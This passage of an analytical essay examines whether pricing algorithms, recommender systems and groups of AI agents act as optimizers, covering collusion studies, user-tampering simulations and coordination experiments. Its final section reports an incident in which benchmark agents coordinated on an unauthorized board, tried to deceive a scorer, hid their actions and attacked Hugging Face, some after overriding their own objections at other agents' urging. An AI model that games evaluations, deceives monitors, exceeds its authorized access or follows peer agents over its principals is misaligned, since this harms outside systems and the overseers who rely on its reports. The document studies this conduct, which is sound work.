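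### Punishment, or just a way back?

Several economists have suspected that the high prices come from poor exploration. A Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that when short-sighted programs also calculated what every other price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random learn collusive strategies.

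*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) is the most thorough challenge to the forced-price-cut test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, stopped all learning, and repeated the test. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and prices then recovered just as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. A punishment scheme can respond to any departure from the usual price, but *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes this behaviour as hard to interpret as collusion, because a seller should normally welcome a rival's price rise.

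Once the programs stop learning, each pair of previous prices leads to exactly one next pair, so we can trace where all 225 price pairs lead. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle of prices. This explains the recovery, since prices in these cases would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same pattern and interpreted it as a way of restarting cooperation.

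A control experiment shows that the return of prices to their starting point proves little by itself. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the programs' tables with random numbers, and prices still returned in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. A single return is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with a trained pair as with a random one. Prices did return much faster with trained pairs, in about 5 steps instead of 14, and more often to high levels.

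Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether any deviation would be profitable. A program that knew its rival's whole table could plan a long series of prices and earn 17.5% more on average, despite the rival's reactions. The threat of those reactions therefore deters a single clumsy price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half their pairs were choosing best responses at the prices they settled on, and that the rest lost very little by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes. Their own pairs were also trained less completely. When they trained five pairs by the original rules, the gain from the best plan was 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gap seems real.

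Even if no punishment is taking place, these pairs are optimizing systems in Flint's sense, since they return to a small set of prices from almost anywhere. That ability belongs to the pair, because when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs with others from different runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier done this with learning switched on, profits fell sharply at first, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

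Even so, the pair is better described as two sellers stuck at profitable prices than as one agent maximizing joint profit. Calvano and colleagues also trained pairs in which one firm had lower costs. This changed how much profit each price earned, and the programs could adapt. A single owner would shift sales towards the lower-cost firm. The programs instead settled on prices that gave a disproportionate share of the extra profit to the less efficient firm. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the average profit gain was 71%, compared with 85% when costs were equal.

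### Real markets

Evidence from real sellers is harder to interpret. Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

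That pattern fits collusion, since a station without competitors has nobody to collude with. But Brown and MacKay have shown that software can raise prices without collusion. If a retailer's program automatically follows a slower rival's price cuts, the rival has less reason to make them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can be high even when one seller never reacts to the other's prices and so cannot punish the other.

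Price records can seldom settle the matter, because they mostly show how programs behave at the prices they have converged on, not how they would behave at other prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that a regulator could demand a copy of the software and test it in a simulated market, which nobody can do with a human manager. The regulator should force prices up as well as down and try the program against unfamiliar rivals. It is also unclear how far the results of existing simulations apply to current software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is especially common in real pricing.

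### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need so many periods of practice that a firm might abandon them before they learn to price well. Language models can set sensible prices from the start. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and pricing to avoid a price war seemed to be part of the reason.

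Language models may not need to discover collusion by trial and error, since their training data includes descriptions of price wars. That makes it less surprising that two copies of the same model would settle on similar prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that most experiments have used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, and asks whether collusion would survive the variety of agents and markets found in practice. Firms started using language models to set prices too recently for field data to answer this.

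Reading a language model's reasoning may not help a regulator much to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The written reasoning of the model that colluded most stated an intention to cooperate, but misdescribed how the model arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices also kept them above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

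Another kind of test ignores intentions and threats. Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a seller should be able to show from its own records that it was competing. The test measures how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices, given what its rivals actually charged. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller charging 1.80 against a rival at 1.80 earns about 0.33 per period, but would have earned about 0.36 by charging 1.70. A seller that passes up that gain period after period fails the test, whether it kept its price high to avoid retaliation or never discovered that a cut would be more profitable. This could be a practical rule for a regulator who cares mainly about what customers pay. But it doesn't distinguish between those two explanations, as the forced price cut was meant to, so it is less useful for finding out whether two programs share a goal.

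## Recommender systems

A recommender system affects people through what it shows them, which can change what they want to see later. The suspicion is that a system whose training rewards engagement, such as clicks or watch time, will make its users easier to predict or satisfy, even though nobody asked it to.

A recommender system has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise the measure that training rewards. The incentive alone does not show that the system acts on it. Suppose a video site shows Emma a lot of chess, and after a few months she likes chess more than she used to. The change in her tastes does not show whether the site was steering her, because it would look the same either way. If the site would have shown her the same videos even if her tastes could never change, her new enthusiasm is a side effect. If she would rather have watched cookery, and the site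 showed her chess because chess fans click more reliably, it was steering her.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. A recommender can cause this shift by changing what its users like, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

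Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" from a learning program if the program would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. The benefits of changing users come later, so a program that learns only from immediate clicks should be blind to them. To check this, they designed very simple "unit tests". In one, a program repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

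| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating stands in for changing users, since it gives up some reward now to make later rounds easier. The researchers set the program to optimize only for the present round's reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

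With ordinary training, programs almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer learning loop, called population-based training, in which many copies of the program learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the loop compares the copies' latest rewards and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards were the same as before, and each copy still learned only from the present round. But copies that happened to have been cooperating received 0 at the time of the comparison, while steady defectors received −0.5, so the loop spread cooperation. Large populations often failed the test. Another test, in which a program could make one number easier to predict by deliberately guessing another one badly, gave similar results.

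Q-learning could fail even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning program that ignored the future still mostly cooperated, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting point. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Making a system short-sighted therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the later benefits of its actions.

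To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that the reward for one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, though with ten learners and a comparison after every round it still occurred up to 20% of the time. With the rotation, none of the Q-learning programs cooperated most of the time. This is also good evidence that the reward had caused the cooperation, which largely disappeared once learners no longer received the reward for their own cooperation.

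They next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page always made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw were more likely to return, so the users would change whatever the recommender did. Adding the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. It also made the mix of users change faster, usually ending with a single type after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the loop produced extra drift only above 60% accuracy, perhaps because weaker recommenders could not exploit the opportunity to change users.

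Swapping environments did not reduce the drift on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the audiences had diverged and each needed different recommendations. The simulation is therefore less convincing than the unit tests. The outer loop increased the drift, but no experiment showed that the extra drift depended on the reward it produced.

Companies may run outer loops without realizing it. If engineers try several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the most engagement, they are selecting for anything that raises engagement over a month, including changes the recommender causes in users. This could happen even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

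### User tampering

Engineers train some recommenders with reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long series of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal diagram of such a system. On one path, a recommendation affects the record of what the user clicked, which determines the reward. Designers want the system to use this path. On another path, a recommendation can change the user's preferences, which affect later clicks and so the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call changing preferences in order to earn reward "user tampering".

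The system never observes users' preferences directly. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram without preferences could not explain this difference.

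The second path shows only that a system *could* learn to tamper. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system actually exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is the same distinction as between steering Emma and changing her by accident.

They then simulated a system that shows each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on research about polarization, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a probability of 0.75.

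Suppose each right-wing post multiplies this user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, and 20 posts remain. Showing only left-wing posts would get 20 × 0.4 = 8 clicks on average. Showing five right-wing posts first would get 0.5 clicks from those posts but raise the probability for left-wing posts to 0.64, so the other 15 would get about 9.7, for a total of 10.2. If posts could not change her click probabilities, the same plan would get 6.5 clicks, and training in that world would not favor it.

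The Q-learning program in the simulation learned a plan of this kind. With partisan users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the posts identifying which side they were on, the second quarter showing them mainly posts from the opposing side, and the second half showing them posts from their own. It did the same with four users it had not been trained on. It showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist, whom no post could polarize.

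Tampering earned surprisingly few extra clicks. A simple rule that picked the first ten posts at random and then stuck to the most successful source earned a similar number, although its random posts would also have polarized some users by accident. The Q-learning program still learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans inferred tampering from the pattern of recommendations. They could have tested their definition directly by training a second program on users whose preferences never changed. The centrist user partly substitutes for this test, since influencing that user brought no benefit and the program did not attempt it.

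### Forecasting changes in users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. A neural network trained on records of what users saw and chose estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule predicts choices from those preferences. To forecast the new recommender's effects, the researchers feed its recommendations to the network, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

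Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used 7,500 to train the network. Users with particular preferences chose less randomly, which made them more profitable to serve. The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if shown random recommendations.

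| What training rewarded | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximized long-term engagement satisfied its users best, but only when judged by the tastes they had after it changed them. What they chose had no value by their original tastes. The system that maximized short-term engagement shifted users' tastes in the same direction but less far, so part of the shift is probably a side effect of recommending what people already like.

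The scores in the table use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the systems were still ranked correctly, but the one trained for long-term engagement looked better than it was. Its three scores totaled 8.91 with the estimated preferences and 6.33 with the true ones. A company could use such forecasts to choose between two recommenders, but they might make either one look better than it is.

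The system in the last row also has a new incentive to keep users as they were. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should want a system that actively keeps people's tastes from changing. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between having no incentive to change preferences and having an incentive to preserve them.

All these simulations were designed so that programs could change users and would be rewarded for doing so. The results show that learning programs can find and use such an opportunity, but not that real recommenders have done so.

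### Studies of real feeds

Some researchers study real recommenders with automated accounts. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) had some bots copy real users' viewing and others follow YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a co-author of the study, who concluded that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that a study with 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 US election found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them.

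Randomized experiments on people can test whether recommendations change opinions, which experiments with bots cannot. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people chose what to watch next from four videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some participants got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got balanced lists. The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The largest significant shift in opinion that Liu and colleagues report from these lists was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sessions averaged only 23 minutes, so the results do not rule out effects from years of watching.

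For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Party loyalty did not change.

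Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. An experiment that only removes an influence can miss its lasting effects, which may be why an earlier experiment that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one found no effect on political attitudes.

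Other researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for 1,256 people on X. Affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, rose when people saw more posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and fell when they saw fewer.

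*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The methods favoured material such as constructive posts and reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap in users' warmth toward the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

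Outsiders used a browser extension to increase the time people spent on X, which suggests that X's ranking system was either optimizing for something else or not maximizing time very well. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, where a system designed mainly for phones might have room for improvement.

### Why effects do not settle the question

The findings of Gauthier and colleagues are consistent with a system that does not optimize for changing anyone's opinions. The average post in X's algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that only predicted which posts people would like could have promoted many posts by conservative activists for that reason, and so changed opinions without benefiting from the change. The owner or engineers might also have favoured such posts deliberately, though Gauthier and colleagues note that the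 platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it.

Finding no effect is just as ambiguous. A system may optimize for changing people and fail, or it may change something that researchers did not measure, such as how often people open the app. Its objective may also be better served by keeping people's tastes fixed, in which case success would look like no effect. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. The program that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, so a study of average opinion might have found no effect.

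Liu, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues chose the rankings they tested. Their experiments show how people respond to a feed, which helps determine whether influence is possible, but they don't show why a company's system recommends what it does.

Patterns that look like tampering also need careful interpretation. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts operated by language models. TikTok's recommendations became more neutral on climate change and vaccines, but on US politics they drifted towards videos that opposed the account's views. The political drift resembles the second phase of the tampering in the simulation. But if the system were tampering, a third phase should follow, in which it returns to videos from the user's own side to gain clicks. Without that phase, political events or the supply of new videos would explain the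 drift more simply.

### Changing whether influence pays

A better test would be a mechanism intervention, in which researchers change whether influencing users improves the system's score, retrain the system, and see whether its recommendations change. Retraining matters because a frozen policy may not adapt. It should include any step in which engineers compare versions and keep the best, since that step could be what reveals the incentive.

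For instance, a company could train two recommenders from the same starting point. The first would earn reward for the clicks that a model predicts from a user's current tastes, and the second for the clicks that the model predicts from the user's original tastes. The second could still change the user's tastes but would gain nothing by doing so. The company would give both systems the same user histories. If they made the same recommendations, any influence on users would probably be a side effect. If only the first kept showing partisans posts they disliked, it would probably be doing so to gain clicks later by changing their tastes.

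People also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user may take up politics on her own, and a system tied to her old tastes would then serve her badly. The two recommenders would differ for a reason other than tampering. The company could reduce this problem by updating the old tastes to match how tastes changed in similar people who had seen other recommendations.

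Simply making the second system short-sighted would be a worse test. A far-sighted system may show people unfamiliar things for an innocent reason, to find out what they like, and a short-sighted system would stop doing that too.

Only the company that runs a recommender could do all this, and outsiders lack full control even over simpler experiments. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' reports that they had used the assigned feed, and they note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling researchers. Companies can cooperate with outsiders, as Meta did with academics on the Facebook and Instagram experiment. A company that did not want to experiment on its users could start with simulated users based on its records, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, but the answer would depend on how realistic the simulated users were.

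### Creators, users and the algorithm

Even if the recommender passed this test, a larger system that includes it might still be steering. In a hypothetical feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, without accounting for later effects, creators notice that angry posts reach more people and write more of them. Some users come to like angry posts and others leave. The next version of the system learns from the clicks of those who remain and ranks angry posts even higher. The whole loop pushes towards anger, although the algorithm is not rewarded for changing anyone. Liu and colleagues mention a related concern, that training systems on behaviour shaped by earlier recommendations can make users more alike.

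The boundary problem therefore arises here too, and creators are a particularly strong candidate for the optimizer because many plan ahead, test different headlines and want their audience to come back. To separate their influence from the algorithm's, a company could retrain the recommender while keeping the set of posts fixed, then keep the recommender fixed while changing what creators earn money for. If users drifted only when creators could respond, the recommender would not be solely responsible.

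Most field experiments cannot detect the wider loop, because they assign individuals to different feeds that draw on the same creators. Stray and colleagues say that their design could not measure the effect of changing a whole platform's ranking. They expect polarization to fall further in that case, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. Testing this would mean changing the feed for entire communities with few creators in common, such as speakers of different languages. There are far fewer such communities than users, so the results would be much less precise.

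## Groups of AI agents

A group of AI agents is easier to study than a market in one respect, because its members usually write down what they are doing. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue that such groups can behave in complex ways and still be inspected, since researchers can read the agents' messages and question the agents directly.

A group of agents may steer toward an outcome that none of its messages mention. Suppose a clinic uses three agents to keep its appointments full. One sends reminders, another gives cancelled slots to whoever replies first, and the third stops booking patients who have missed two appointments. Gradually the clinic sees fewer people who work long shifts. The agents' messages are all about reminders and slots, so reading them wouldn't reveal whether the group is steering toward patients who are easy to schedule. To test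 this, the clinic could add evening appointments for shift workers. If the agents' combined actions soon filled those appointments with other people too, the group would be an optimizer in the broad sense.

Jørgensen and colleagues mention a more alarming possibility, that agents could combine individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

### A guessing game without messages

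Agents can also coordinate without sending any messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for this in a game where ten agents each propose a whole number and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many others are playing.

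The game is hard for agents that all respond in the same way. Suppose the target is 500 and ten agents each guess 60, for a total of 600. After learning that this is too high, they all lower their guesses by 20, and the total falls to 400. They then all go back up by 20, and the total keeps alternating between 600 and 400. If only half of them had lowered their guesses, the total would have been 500. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

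Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, the agents received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

### Measuring synergy

Riedl's main measure is synergy, the information that variables provide together but not separately, as a group's state and the weather did in the earlier example. A staircase light with a switch at each end is another example. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, a rule called "exclusive or", so you need to know both positions to work out whether it is on.

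The table compares this light with two others when each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The numbers are bits of information about whether the light is on.

| How the light works | From switch A | From switch B | From both | Kind of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It follows A, and B does nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| It follows A, and B always matches A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
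| It is on when A and B differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy |

Real cases are usually mixtures, so Riedl used a method called partial information decomposition to split the total into these parts. For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much synergy their present guesses had about their next ones. A second measure concerned the whole group:

score = *I*(group's error now; its next error) − Σ *I*(one agent's guess now; group's next error).

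Here *I* is mutual information, and the sum runs over the agents. A positive score means the group's total predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do.

Some synergy could come from the rules of the game, because the feedback depends on the total, which no single guess reveals. Agents might also seem connected just because they all drift in the same direction over time. To control for such spurious coupling, Riedl shuffled the guesses among agents to break the link between a guess and the agent that made it. Riedl also shifted agents' sequences of guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others. Other controls were to remove time trends and repeat the analysis against a baseline model with no synergy between agents.

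### What the groups did

Synergy remained after these controls in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of groups had a whole-group score significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce. Combining the results of all groups gave *p*-values below 10<sup>−16</sup> in every condition. The test may therefore detect a slight tendency across hundreds of groups, but it could not reliably detect synergy in any one of them.

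A more conservative version of the score gave the strongest evidence of synergy for the groups with plain instructions (*p* = 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>) and the weakest for those told to think about the other agents (*p* = 0.02). Synergy is therefore not the same as good coordination. Riedl describes the plain groups as having strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents.

Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. That instruction also made groups more predictable. Riedl measured how well the guesses of any three agents together predicted the group's next error. After correction for bias, the result was around zero for the plain and persona groups but clearly positive for groups given the instruction (*p* = 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>). The best pair of the three agents provided most of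 this information. Riedl suggests that agents that see only shared feedback align with it instead of forming more complicated links.

Riedl concludes that the groups in the third condition act as integrated, goal-directed units. The measurements support "integrated" better than "goal-directed", because groups that were better at pursuing the target should have reached it more often, and the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (*p* = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs agents that make different contributions and agree on what they are trying to do. The instruction's indirect effect on success, through increased synergy, fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

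Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 and also showed synergy. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly stayed stuck between too high and too low. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned endlessly about how to reconcile its own strategy with the group's feedback.

### Integration without a goal

The staircase light has a full bit of synergy but no goal. Riedl similarly notes that such structure arises in simple models of contagion and does not imply sophisticated thought.

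The guessing game also could not reveal a hidden group goal, since every agent's instructions stated what the group was supposed to achieve. A mechanism intervention would be a better test of whether the group pursues the target. For example, Riedl could change the game so that higher guesses lower the total. Agents that follow the rule "too high, so go lower" would then push the total further from the target, whereas a group pursuing the target would learn to guess higher when the total is too high.

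Shared training can also make agents look like a group. Najarro and colleagues discuss how populations of language models form norms and divide into roles, citing experiments by Ashery and colleagues in 2025 and Ferrarotti and colleagues in 2026. Najarro and colleagues attribute this behaviour to what the models learned before they interacted, rather than to an ability to act on their own initiative. Experimenters should therefore also run copies of a model separately and compare their results with the group's.

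Najarro and colleagues also point out that agents' memory files can be edited as well as read. A researcher can change a sentence in one agent's memory, rerun the group and see what happens. Unlike reading the text alone, this could show whether the group depends on it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to.

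Many of the tasks were, by accident, impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

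The attack would seem pointless to an observer who looked only at its actual effect on the agents' scores. It makes sense only if she also attributes a false belief about the test to the agents. A method that scores behaviour by how well it serves a goal could therefore miss this goal entirely, unless it used the agents' beliefs about the test instead of the facts.

### How the investigators inferred a motive

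METR used AI agents to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for joining. The transcripts included the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions. The readers tagged every reason that each agent seemed to have:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
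| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the readers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It also considers the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

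OpenAI gives more weight to solutions, and says in its technical report that the agents looked to cheat by finding them online. METR's ordering seems more plausible for the agents that already had their answers and were confident that their tasks were impossible, because they had little use for another answer but needed to know how to get one accepted.

The behaviour of one coordinating agent provides some evidence. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software that the agents had to exploit, and it assigned others to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted to attack Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped because it ran out of budget.

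### Text and behaviour

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives is text, either their private reasoning or their messages to one another. The private reasoning is probably better evidence, because agents often wrote messages to persuade one another. For example, some acted as recruiters and pressed others to keep promises. The agents put a lot of effort into disguising the actions in their transcripts, but METR found no evidence that they reasoned about falsifying their thoughts to fool the scorer. This makes the private reasoning more credible, but it is still a kind of self-report, with the weaknesses already described.

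METR found that some messages made little sense to people without the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, although other agents often seemed to understand them at once. People may therefore need help interpreting even a complete record written in something close to English.

The agents' actions also provide evidence. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Participation rose from about 20% soon after one agent showed that part of the attack would work. This suggests that the agents were responding to an opportunity, but it doesn't show what they wanted from it.

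The agents also compensated for setbacks. One team restored a missing shared file even though the agent responsible for it was not responding, much as Flint's builders would put back a missing wall. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. It announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. When the responsible agent returned, it thanked the other agent and left it in charge.

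METR's investigation leaves much uncertain. Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents ran on the same model. Sol often adopted the agents' viewpoint, and METR could not rule out that it lied. Most of the other agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not run because OpenAI had restricted access to it, so they could not test what those agents would have done in other circumstances.

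### One agent, many agents or a borrowed goal

The agents sometimes called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm", and Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) repeated their talk of "sacrifice" for the collective. This language is weak evidence that they shared a goal. The attack on Hugging Face has at least three possible explanations. The group may have acted as one collective agent, each agent may have wanted to pass the test, or the goal of attacking Hugging Face may have spread from agent to agent.

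The best evidence for a collective agent is that some members risked their own tasks to help others. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, to learn something useful to the rest. But many volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, because their transcripts already showed the improperly obtained answer. One volunteer with a large remaining budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared mostly about its own score could reason the same way.

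Another agent, by contrast, put its own task ahead of an experiment it had proposed, in which an agent about to finish would leave behind a program to report on the scorer. Several others tried this, but when its own turn came, the agent decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit and deleted the program minutes before submitting.

Pure self-interest doesn't explain the agents' behavior either. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any trying to free-ride on common projects. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, helping one another may have been a habit or a weak second goal, and need not mean that a group goal had replaced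 the agents' own goals.

The group was also badly coordinated at times. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents refused to take part in the attack. A model that represents a group as a single decision-maker would probably predict the behaviour of a small team, such as the one that replaced its missing file, better than the behaviour of all 700 attackers.

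Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, favours the third explanation and describes the goal of hacking the site as "supplied by another AI agent and not by any human". OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident. In its example, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

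But only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample seemed to join because of an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all of them saw some use for the attack in passing the test. Levine is probably right about the agents' means but wrong about their goal. They were already trying to pass when they found the board, and most then adopted the attack as a way to do so. One agent cited both the task and its peers when it overrode its own objection: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

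Researchers could test the three explanations in a sealed simulation with an imaginary company as the target. Each explanation predicts something different, at least in its pure form:

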